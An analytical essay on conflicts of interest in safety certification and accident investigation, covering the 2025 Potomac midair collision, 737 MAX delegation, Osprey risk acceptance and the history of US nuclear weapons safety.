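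The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. This division is reasonable because the FAA designed the route, had the authority to close it and held most of the evidence. Civilian oversight before the accident therefore produced no better a result than the Army's, and its failure was arguably less excusable. Outsiders can see this clearly because the civil system had recorded the warnings and an independent agency published them. Even so, Homendy complained that the FAA had repeatedly failed to supply information it had promised.

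### The Army's own report

The Army began its own inquiry after the NTSB's public hearings in summer 2025, according to Fox 5 DC's *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision*. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry finished the report in May 2026. The victims' families pressed the Army every day on social media to release it. The Army gave the families copies in October. It published the report only after they had distributed it, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

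McCurry found failures at every level but named the two broken radio messages as the most important contributing factor. The Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026) adds that he stressed that the controller, an FAA employee, could have prevented the crash, while the NTSB focused on years of missed warnings. The Army, like the Navy in the McCain case, gave more weight to the last few minutes.

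McCurry did criticise the Army, though. According to AVweb's *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision*, he found gaps in pilot training, poor tracking of near-misses and too little coordination with the FAA. He also recommended traffic receivers for Army flights over busy cities, a step towards what the NTSB wanted. His agreement with the NTSB is not strong independent confirmation, because he completed his report four months after the NTSB announced its findings.

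*Unpublished Army Report on Deadly Helicopter-Jet Crash Frustrates Victims' Families*, a Western Journal article that relies on The Washington Post, describes large redactions in the published version, including some of the findings on the altimeter. An altimeter that reads too low matters to every controller who guides an older Black Hawk past an airliner, so the need to encourage candour does not explain why those findings were redacted.

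### What published recommendations achieve

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of Route 4 whenever airliners were using the smaller runway. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. This was as fast as any correction in the civilian cases, but controllers had first proposed it 12 years earlier.

The other recommendations have moved more slowly. In July 2026 Homendy said that many of the serious gaps remained and that all 50 recommendations were needed (WTOP, *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations*, 2026). The main dispute was over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position ("Out") and receive other aircraft's broadcasts ("In"). The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, but the NTSB found that this made no difference because the airliner could not receive the signal. With working equipment on both aircraft,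 the jet's pilots could have had their first warning 59 seconds before impact.

The Senate passed a bill to require the equipment and narrow the military's exemption. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for it, one vote short of the two-thirds majority the procedure required. The House later passed a weaker bill. Negotiators reached a deal on 17 November, and Senator Ted Cruz said it would make all planes in busy airspace broadcast their location, according to *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (CBS News, 2026). The next day, however, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the provisions on military aircraft were still under negotiation.

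### Outside investigators for armed forces

Other countries have made investigators more independent of commanders. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The British government appointed a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that a careless safety assessment had missed the fire risk, and he blamed the Ministry of Defence, two contractors and ten named people. An investigator following Annex 13 would not have assigned blame in this way.

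The ministry responded by creating a military aviation regulator and a permanent team of accident investigators. The investigators now belong to the Defence Safety Authority, which is separate from the commands that operate the aircraft. The authority's head orders an inquiry into the most serious accidents and normally publishes the report with sensitive passages removed. The reports on crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drone, for example, cover the landing software and the operators' use of an override in detail. This is an improvement on an inquiry run by the commander concerned, but the authority is still part of the ministry whose accidents it investigates.

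The Netherlands and Sweden go further, because their civil accident boards can investigate the armed forces. In July 2016 a mortar shell exploded during an exercise in Mali and killed two Dutch peacekeepers. The Dutch Safety Board found that the defence ministry had skipped its own safety checks when it bought the shells, assuming that the United States had already tested them. The defence minister and the chief of the armed forces resigned within days of the report. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority investigated the 2012 crash of a Norwegian military transport aircraft into Sweden's highest mountain, which killed five people. It found that civilian controllers had cleared the crew to descend below the height of the surrounding mountains, that the crew had not noticed the danger, and that the controllers' and the crew's organisations both had weaknesses. It could trace the error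 from the civilian controllers to the military crew, as the NTSB did in Washington.

These examples show that civilians can investigate weapons and military flights, even on a deployment, and still publish useful findings. But the NTSB would need many more investigators to take over all US military accidents, including the 39 Class A mishaps of a year like 2025. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that the Washington investigation alone occupied 50 to 60 NTSB staff and produced 19,000 pages of evidence. A more practical reform would let the NTSB review a sample of safety-board reports, including the privileged parts, and publish its opinion of their quality.

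### American disclosure measures of 2025 and 2026

Congress has tried outside review before, creating the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety after more than 6,000 non-combat accidents between 2013 and 2018 (Defense Daily, *Military Aviation Commission Advises Creation of Joint Safety Council*). The commission visited flight lines and reviewed thousands of accident reports. It complained of too few flying hours, poor training and a relentless workload (USNI News, *Report of National Commission on Military Aviation Safety on Aviation Mishaps*, 2020). It also urged the services to make full use of flight-data monitoring and confidential reporting. More than four years later, at the time of the Washington collision, the Army was still not monitoring its helicopters' flight data. The Pentagon did set up the Joint Safety Council that the commission had proposed.

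In late 2025 Senator Warren obtained a more direct measure, an instruction in the committee report accompanying the annual defence bill. It required the Joint Safety Council and the services to give the Senate Armed Services Committee summaries of all safety-board investigations from January 2022 to July 2025, and any corrective actions, by 1 April 2026. There appears to be no public record of whether the Pentagon delivered them. Instructions in committee reports are not legally binding, although departments usually follow them. Even if the summaries arrived, they went to the committee rather than to the public, so independent engineers still cannot check them.

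The Pentagon set up its Aviation Mishap Task Force on 15 January 2026 without announcing it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned it in written testimony in April, and Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that it would draw on the services' data and contribute to a safety action plan. As of early December, neither findings nor a plan appears to be public. The task force's instructions already listed one risk factor, the temporary budgets that Congress passes when it cannot agree on a full budget. Irregular funding may well disrupt training and maintenance, and the 2020 commission also asked for steadier funding. But the Pentagon is investigating itself, and it has an obvious interest in finding a cause for which Congress is responsible.

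## When the body that buys or promotes a system also certifies it

The Pentagon's mishap task force is examining accidents for which the Pentagon itself may be responsible. The same conflict of interest can arise years before an accident, when someone decides whether a system is safe enough to use. Armed forces usually make that decision about equipment they have ordered. In civil aviation, an outside regulator, the FAA, is responsible for the decision but leaves most of the work to the manufacturer's employees.

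The argument against both arrangements has three premises:

1. The certifier pays for delay, in missed deadlines, extra cost or angry superiors.
2. The certifier depends on the developer for most of what it knows about the system.
3. If the system later kills people, the certifier rarely pays for it.

If all three are true, a certifier has a reason to approve a doubtful system, may never learn why it is doubtful, and has little to fear from being wrong. Tired people under a deadline can then approve it without being dishonest, by giving the design the benefit of the doubt.

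### How the FAA delegates certification

US law has allowed the FAA to delegate certification work for more than 50 years. Under the present system, which the FAA created in 2005, it authorises a whole company to maintain a unit of employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf while staying on the company's payroll. The FAA is supposed to check novel and safety-critical items itself.

In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 per cent) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. The committee called the delegation excessive, but the percentages alone do not prove this because they count every task equally, whether or not a mistake could bring down an aircraft. Boeing's share was also not unusual, since in 2018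 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

How much the FAA delegated matters less than whether it understood the parts of the design that could cause a crash. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined this for the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA had set up with members from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA itself. The members concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays closely involved. Most aviation authorities also delegate, so the members had some interest in defending the practice.

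They criticized the FAA's use of it much more strongly. The agency knew too little about MCAS, the software that pushed the MAX's nose down, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted, and it did not update some of those documents when the design changed. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. On this evidence, the FAA did depend on Boeing for knowledge.

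### What Boeing's representatives knew

The House committee documented four cases in which authorised representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. In 2013 one agreed to play down MCAS as a new function. Four representatives knew of the simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose sensor-disagreement alert did not work. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

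The employee who asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor was also an authorised representative, working on the FAA's behalf. The employee had asked almost exactly the right question nearly three years before the first crash, but there is no sign that it reached the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that representatives did not always break the rules by not passing such information on, because they often had no duty to do so.

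Pressure may explain some of the silence. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular finding, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the schedule pressure was clear. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and after the first flight in 2016 Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer restricted stock options, partly for staying on schedule.

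Delay hurts the FAA less, because it loses no sales when an aircraft is late. Congress also removed the promotion of aviation from the agency's formal mission in 1996. Yet in a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on rudder cables for Boeing's MAX and lightning protection for its 787.

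The premise about accidents is weakest in the civilian case. The MAX crashes and grounding cost Boeing roughly 20 billion dollars, far more than a second sensor input and simulator training would have. A company that had foreseen this would have delayed the aircraft. But the people who met the deadline were rewarded in 2016. The losses came in 2019 and fell mostly on shareholders, so the people whose decisions led to the crashes did not necessarily lose much.

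### The 2020 reform and Boeing's position in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main provisions on delegation respond closely to what had gone wrong.

| Problem in the MAX programme | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not have to tell the FAA everything it knew about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose how safety-critical systems work and fail, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command |
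| The FAA accepted untested assumptions about pilots | The FAA must review such assumptions before it delegates work on critical design features |
| Boeing chose the representatives | The FAA approves new representatives and assigns its own advisers to them |
| Representatives felt under pressure | Companies may not interfere with their work, and they may speak to the FAA directly |

One provision also showed that lawmakers are under pressure to avoid delays. The FAA had excused the MAX from a rule on modern crew-alerting systems, which help pilots decide which fault to deal with first, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 law barred such exceptions for airliners certified after December 2022. When two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, Congress let them keep the old system in return for other safety improvements. This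 was defensible, because pilots who switch between versions with different alerts might confuse them. But a large number of orders was at stake, and Congress had set the deadline itself only two years earlier.

The law also required an expert panel to review safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had made retaliation against them harder but not impossible, since the company could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

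In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to have its employees certify on the FAA's behalf, for three years from 1 June. The FAA had separately taken away Boeing's power to issue the final certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which it could not do when Boeing inspected everything.

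### How a military programme office accepts a risk

A military aircraft's programme office manages the purchase and the contractor, then keeps a register of the aircraft's known hazards for as long as it flies. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and likelihood, and the grade determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. The table shows how this works for a hazard that could kill the crew.

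| Risk level | Estimated likelihood | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Will probably happen at some time in the aircraft's life | The service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | Unlikely, but possible | The executive who oversees the programme |
| Medium | So unlikely that nobody expects it | The programme manager |

A "medium" risk can therefore be fatal. Everyone listed in the last column also belongs to the organisation that buys the aircraft. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. This is a real check, but the users also have a reason to accept the risk because they need the aircraft.

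The V-22 Osprey, the tilting-rotor aircraft whose gearbox failed off Japan in 2023, is an example of this. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the Osprey's programme office had closed 45 of the 79 risk assessments identified since 2010. Of the other 34, six covered general dangers such as bird strikes, which the programme has accepted permanently. The remaining 28 were serious or medium risks specific to the Osprey. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. Most Osprey hazards are mechanical and don't involve automation, but a software hazard would go through the same process.

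According to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*, the Navy's own review found that risks the office already knew about had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of 12 Class A mishaps over four years. One of those risks was that a slipping clutch can suddenly re-engage, the failure that killed five Marines in California in 2022. The Marine Corps had known about the clutch problem for more than a decade.

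These findings do not quite fit the argument that a certifier with a conflict of interest would approve dangers an impartial one would reject. The office had not decided how to respond to many of the Osprey's risks, and crews flew with them in the meantime. In *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress for the GAO, Moldafsky (2026) attributed the delays to unclear priorities, shifting funds, difficult engineering and the need to take aircraft out of service for repairs. The Navy does not expect to finish fixing the gearbox until 2034, and an independent certifier could not produce a new one sooner.

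An independent certifier, however, could have set a deadline for each decision and restricted flying until the decision was made. Restrictions were possible, since the three services that fly the Osprey grounded it for more than three months after the 2023 crash. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also recommended improvements, but Defense One reports that nobody had a way to check whether they were made. The conflict of interest helps explain this lack of urgency, because the organisation responsible for closing old risks would have lost money and flying time by doing so.

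The office also left out some risks for a reason that had little to do with the manufacturer. Osprey units named inexperienced crews and overstretched maintenance staff among their top safety concerns, but the office ruled these out of scope because the services manage people and training. As a result, nobody analysed them alongside the aircraft's mechanical faults, although Pentagon officials said that accidents often combine the two.

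Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, rejects the GAO's view that the Osprey is unusually dangerous. He blames accidents across many military fleets on underfunded training and maintenance. That is plausible, but his evidence on the Osprey is mixed. He gives the Marine version's rate as 2.56 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in one place and about 3.4 in another, and only the lower figure is below the Marine Corps average of 2.67 that he cites. He also accuses the GAO of treating crew and maintenance problems as secondary, although its first recommendation was that the programme should include them. Even an average accident rate would not explain why known risks stayed unresolved for nine years. The Pentagon accepted all five of the GAO's recommendations, but they were all still open in July 2026.

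Armed forces lose their own people and aircraft in accidents, but those who manage the purchase of an aircraft rarely fly in it, and American law limits the institutions' liability. Since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. In 1988 it protected contractors from liability for a design defect if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. An airline passenger's family can usually sue the manufacturer over the same kind of defect.

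### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress recognised the conflict in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate must confirm the director, who works outside the programme offices and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office approves plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions. It then judges whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works for the troops who will use it, but it cannot stop production.

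Its advice can still matter. In November 2000 the office reported that the Osprey could perform its missions but was not suitable for service, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The next month an Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. After a hydraulic line burst, the crew repeatedly pressed a reset button, as their procedures required. Each time, a software fault made the aircraft lurch, until they lost control. The crash was an automation accident, but the office had warned about reliability in general, not this fault. The Pentagon postponed full production and approved it in 2005, after a redesign and new tests.

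In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than 300 million dollars a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office would struggle to oversee important programmes. Much of the early criticism likewise predicted harm that nobody could yet measure. With half the staff, the office must either follow fewer programmes or examine each less closely. Any damage may take years to appear, because a poorly tested weapon looks the same as a well-tested one until someone uses it in combat.

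The services also do their own testing, so some of the work may be duplication. But the service that wants the weapon runs those tests, and they can be too predictable, as the GAO's criticism of the Aegis trials shows.

### Britain's separate regulator

The Nimrod review led Britain to set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies new types of aircraft and audits the organisations that run them. A separate part of the Ministry of Defence buys the aircraft. Named commanders, called duty holders, are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

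This system separates three jobs that overlap in the American one. The buyers supply evidence about the aircraft, a commander decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and the regulator checks both. A named duty holder would find it harder to put off a decision about a fatal risk for nine years, because the decision would clearly be theirs.

The regulator is still part of the ministry, and separating certification from purchasing does not guarantee a safe aircraft. The Army's Watchkeeper drone was due in service in 2010 but was not cleared for regular flying until 2014, partly because certification took so long. Five had crashed by the summer of 2018, though no one was killed. An independent certifier has less reason to hurry than a buyer, but it may not understand new software any better.

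### Ding's argument about software

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that military software becomes prone to accidents before certification, while officials and contractors are writing its requirements. The armed forces have traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which designers fix the requirements first, programmers build to them, and users try the result near the end. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made in the concept stage.

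He describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing displays because they do not know how crews work. They miss hazards that a user would have foreseen, such as a Patriot battery running for days without a restart. And by the time users discover a problem, changing the design costs too much. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, recalled one early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money, so it issued the panel anyway.

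Ding presents good evidence that users had little say. Matt Jaffe recalled that the Navy's feedback on the Aegis requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours. Those who modernised the McCain's steering controls did not consult the Navy's own human-factors specialists. The Navy surveyed its crews about touch-screen throttles only after the collision, though it could have done so years earlier.

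It is harder to show that the process caused the accidents. The waterfall method was standard for military software of that period, so developers used it for systems with good records as well as bad ones. It cannot by itself explain why the Vincennes fired and other Aegis ships did not. Perrow's theory better explains the ghost missile tracks of 2003, and poor training accounts for much of what went wrong aboard the McCain and in the Patriot batteries. Ding accepts that there were several causes, and argues that the way the armed forces developed the software often created the complexity and the training burden.

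The 737 MAX, which is not among his cases, shows that early feedback helps only if somebody has the authority and the motive to change the design. Boeing's test pilots, who are close to being users, tried MCAS in simulators years before any airline flew it, but the design still went wrong because Boeing did not act on what they found.

Ding's one success story is the software that planned the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had built it in short cycles, with users trying each version. The US military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the evacuation, far more than the designers had expected, and the software began to fail. Kessel Run's engineers consulted the planners and fixed it within 12 hours. Ding notes that this was a single mission, and that an error would probably have sent an aircraft to the wrong airfield rather than shot one down.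 Frequent changes are also risky, as Knight Capital's botched update showed.

### The case for keeping expertise and certification together

Kessel Run complicates the case for separating developers from certifiers, because the Air Force commissioned, wrote and used the software. A separate body that had to approve every repair might have delayed the evacuation. The engineers could act quickly because they already understood the program and could talk directly to its users.

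Airliners raise the same problem on a larger scale. Boeing's engineers know far more about its aircraft than any regulator could learn from documents, and delegation gives the FAA access to specialists it could not afford to employ. If FAA staff had to check everything themselves, routine items would take up much of their time and leave less for the dangerous ones. Supporters can also point to the safety record from 2010 to 2018, when US airlines operated roughly 10.5 to 11 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. That is impressive, but many of the aircraft were older designs that the FAA had certified before the present system took full effect in 2009. Two airliners developed under that system, the 787 and the MAX, were both grounded for a time.

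In the armed forces, the strongest reason for letting the operator accept risks is that refusing to fly may also lead to deaths. Laird points out that the Osprey, with its speed and range, can get troops out of danger faster than a helicopter can. A commander responsible for the mission has to consider the risks of both flying and not flying, while a regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents might give too little weight to the risks of not flying.

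These are good reasons to use the developer's knowledge and to let commanders decide which risks a mission justifies, but not to let the same organisation decide what outsiders are told. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended more experienced engineers at the FAA, and open communication between them and Boeing's representatives without fear of punishment, rather than an end to delegation. The representative who asked about the single sensor in 2015 had the necessary expertise but was not required to raise the question with anyone who could withhold the certificate.

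## What was learned from nuclear weapons accidents

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons, did more than the Boeing employee who asked about the single sensor. In 1974 they warned the officials in charge, in writing, that several bombs and missiles might not be safe in a fire or a crash. The Air Force still kept one of those missiles loaded on its alert bombers until 1990.

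Few nuclear weapons accidents were automation accidents, since most began with a collision, a fire or a dropped tool. They still belong in the comparison because they provide the longest record of whether a secretive organisation corrects a dangerous design, and because the remedies were largely automatic devices for keeping a weapon safe.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

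A bomb of this type went through most of its arming steps automatically after release. Cords pulled out its safety pins as it left the aircraft, a parachute opened, and a timer and batteries started. At Goldsboro, the aircraft's break-up pulled out the pins just as a deliberate release would have, according to Sandia reports posted by the National Security Archive (2022). One bomb then continued through the normal sequence, and only a switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion. Goldsboro therefore counts as an automation accident, a near-miss in which a crash started an automatic sequence designed for a deliberate release.

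The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. When it hit the ground, the shock turned its safety switch to "armed". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the shock also broke the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed to explode.

Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Weaver, another Sandia engineer, writes in the history *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that crews had sometimes flown with this kind of switch closed by mistake or because of a short circuit.

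Sandia's analysts asked the Air Force to speed up a change already under way to remove the cords. The flights continued, and in January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. The United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and took until April to recover one of the others from the sea.

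On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed in flames near the American base at Thule, Greenland, and again scattered plutonium. The Pentagon cancelled the airborne alert the next day, almost seven years after Goldsboro. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, because the bomber had been circling there to watch over the base's early-warning radar.

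Ending the flights reduced accidents. The official American list has 31 serious nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1968 and only one since. The drop came from having far fewer bombs in the air, since the bombs themselves were no safer in 1968 than in 1967.

### Devices that need no operator

Early atomic bombs were very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion in a crash, because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core built in. These took less time to prepare for use, but their safety depended on switches.

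In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard for those switches that limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in any accident. That year Sandia set up a safety department under the engineer William Stevens. His colleagues burned and crushed weapon parts and found that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity and that melting solder could reconnect a broken circuit.

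By 1972 Sandia had a design that did not require engineers to predict every accident. A barrier surrounds the parts that set off the weapon and keeps stray electricity out. Current can enter only through two switches called "strong links". One closes only when it receives a coded pattern sent by the crew, and the other only when it detects the motion of a real flight to the target. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. The barrier also encloses a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. In a fire, the weapon should therefore become unable to explode before the strong links fail.

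If each strong link has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, the chance that both fail is one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. If one accident in 10,000 is violent enough to defeat both links at once, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex weapons.

These devices do not stop conventional explosive from scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares. The laboratories developed a less sensitive explosive to address this danger. The older kind can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the new kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. But the new kind has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier.

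### Sixteen years from warning to withdrawal

The table shows how long the main corrections took.

| What people knew, and when | What they did, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro shows that a bomber on airborne alert can crash and start arming its bombs, January 1961 | The Pentagon ends the flights, January 1968 | 7 years |
| Sandia designs the strong and weak links, 1972 | The first bomb with them enters service, 1977 | 5 years |
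| Engineers identify ways to make existing weapons safer, 1973 | Work on those weapons begins, 1984 | 11 years |
| Engineers raise concerns about the SRAM, a short-range missile carried by bombers, 1974 | The Pentagon takes it off alert bombers, June 1990 | 16 years |
| The Pentagon sets its safety standard, 1968 | 52 per cent of weapons have the links, start of 1990 | 22 years, and unfinished |

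In 1974, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be altered or retired. Sandia's engineers also showed officials a board of burned and crushed parts. According to Stevens, the Pentagon mostly delayed, and one senior official took the briefing as an attack on how he managed the stockpile.

Later studies singled out four weapons as urgent. Officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, they could keep studying the problem and wait for better replacements. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons, including SRAMs, caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, the kind of accident that worried Sandia most. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

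Outsiders finally forced a decision on the SRAM. Senator John Glenn took up the matter in 1989, and The Washington Post reported it in 1990. That May, Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney took the SRAM off alert in June.

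Congress then asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found "no technical reasons" for further delay in fitting the safety devices. The Drell panel also found a conflict of interest, because the service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members usually reported to that service. The panel wanted independent "red teams" to look for flaws, with direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted to require designers to prove that a weapon was safe, instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

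The armed forces had reasons for caution. A weapon has to work when a president orders its use, and every added switch is one more part that can fail. The journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes a safety mechanism in a 1960s submarine warhead that worked so badly that the Navy lost confidence in the warhead and had to replace it. Altering old weapons was also expensive, and many were due for retirement.

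These arguments can justify postponing a retrofit, but they hardly justify keeping the SRAM on bombers that practised starting their engines beside other loaded aircraft. Removing it required an order but no new hardware. While the Soviet Union was a threat, the order would have deprived the bombers of a weapon they could fire at air defences. By June 1990 the Cold War was ending and that loss mattered much less, which probably helped Cheney decide.

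### Why SAC and the Pentagon learned slowly

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined SAC's accidents and argued that organisations like SAC have trouble learning from them. Leaders tend to blame operators, because this protects the system and the people who run it. People who expect blame report fewer of their mistakes. Secrecy keeps the reports they do make from others who could use them, and competing departments interpret accidents in ways that protect their budgets and authority.

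Much of the Sandia record supports him. When Sandia managers nicknamed an early safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. They took a proposal about switches as an accusation against their crews. A 1959 Sandia study had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and it recommended that the Pentagon report every accident to the agency that built the weapons.

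In December 1964, technicians at a missile silo in South Dakota accidentally fired a small rocket by repeatedly removing and replacing a fuse. The rocket sent a 1.2-megaton warhead falling 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force was ready to move the warhead without outside advice, but a laboratory official told it to wait for people who knew the design, because a static spark might have set something off. Sandia's report recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents "whether requested or not".

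Stevens finished his history of these disputes in 2001 and wanted nuclear weapons specialists to read it widely, but the Department of Energy raised the classification of even his shortened version. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and could publish it only in 2022, with parts removed.

After 1974, Sandia understood the danger and had a remedy. Its engineers had briefed about 800 people from outside the laboratory by 1985, but most of them had other priorities or no authority to pay for the changes. Of the reasons Sagan gives, competing interests best explain the delay in making those changes. Secrecy and poor reporting explain more about the 1960s, when many of the designers had not seen the accident reports.

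Defenders of high reliability theory have a strong reply, which is that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The switch at Goldsboro may have been simple, but it was there as a backup and it worked. Sandia's safety department, which tested its own laboratory's designs to destruction, also looks much like the organisations the theory's defenders admire.

### What no explosions can and cannot show

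*Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress by the weapons physicist Kidder, called the nuclear safety record "perfect". A record of no accidental nuclear explosions rules out a very high risk. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that put the chance of an atomic bomb going off by accident at 100 per cent per decade if crews loaded such bombs onto aircraft. Crews did load them onto aircraft, and none went off by accident.

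The same study put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade, and the record is consistent with that estimate. Loaded bombers stood on alert for a little over three decades, until 1991. At that rate, there was about an even chance that those years would pass without such an explosion.

Evidence from individual accidents is also thin. Schlosser reports that Stevens searched the files around 1968 and found 23 weapons that had been in fires without a nuclear explosion. If each fire was an independent test, a 12 per cent risk of explosion per fire would still produce 23 safe outcomes one time in 20. The tests were not fully independent, since all four bombs at Thule burned in the same crash. Showing by experience alone that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million accidents.

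Other evidence is therefore needed. Close calls help because they show how many safeguards failed and whether the remaining one was reliable. At Goldsboro most of the safeguards had failed, and the remaining switch was of a kind that had failed on other flights. Experiments and calculations also help, and they can show that earlier confidence was misplaced. In the late 1980s faster computers let the laboratories simulate explosions in three dimensions. The United States had gone more than 40 years without an unintended nuclear explosion when the Drell panel reported that, for some warheads, one turned out to be more likely than anyone had believed.

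The system could act quickly when the danger was clear and the fix was simple. The panel praised the rapid modification of nuclear artillery shells, whose problems had just been discovered. But it warned that a "successful—and lucky" system must not become complacent about the stockpile as a whole.

### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. The crew did not know the warheads were nuclear. The cruise missiles they were delivering for disposal were all supposed to carry dummy warheads.

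Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. An officer from the bomber's crew made the last check but inspected only the missiles under one wing, which did carry dummy warheads. The aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before the ground crew came to unload it and, following its procedures, found the error. The four checks were nominally independent, but each group could assume that another had inspected the missiles.

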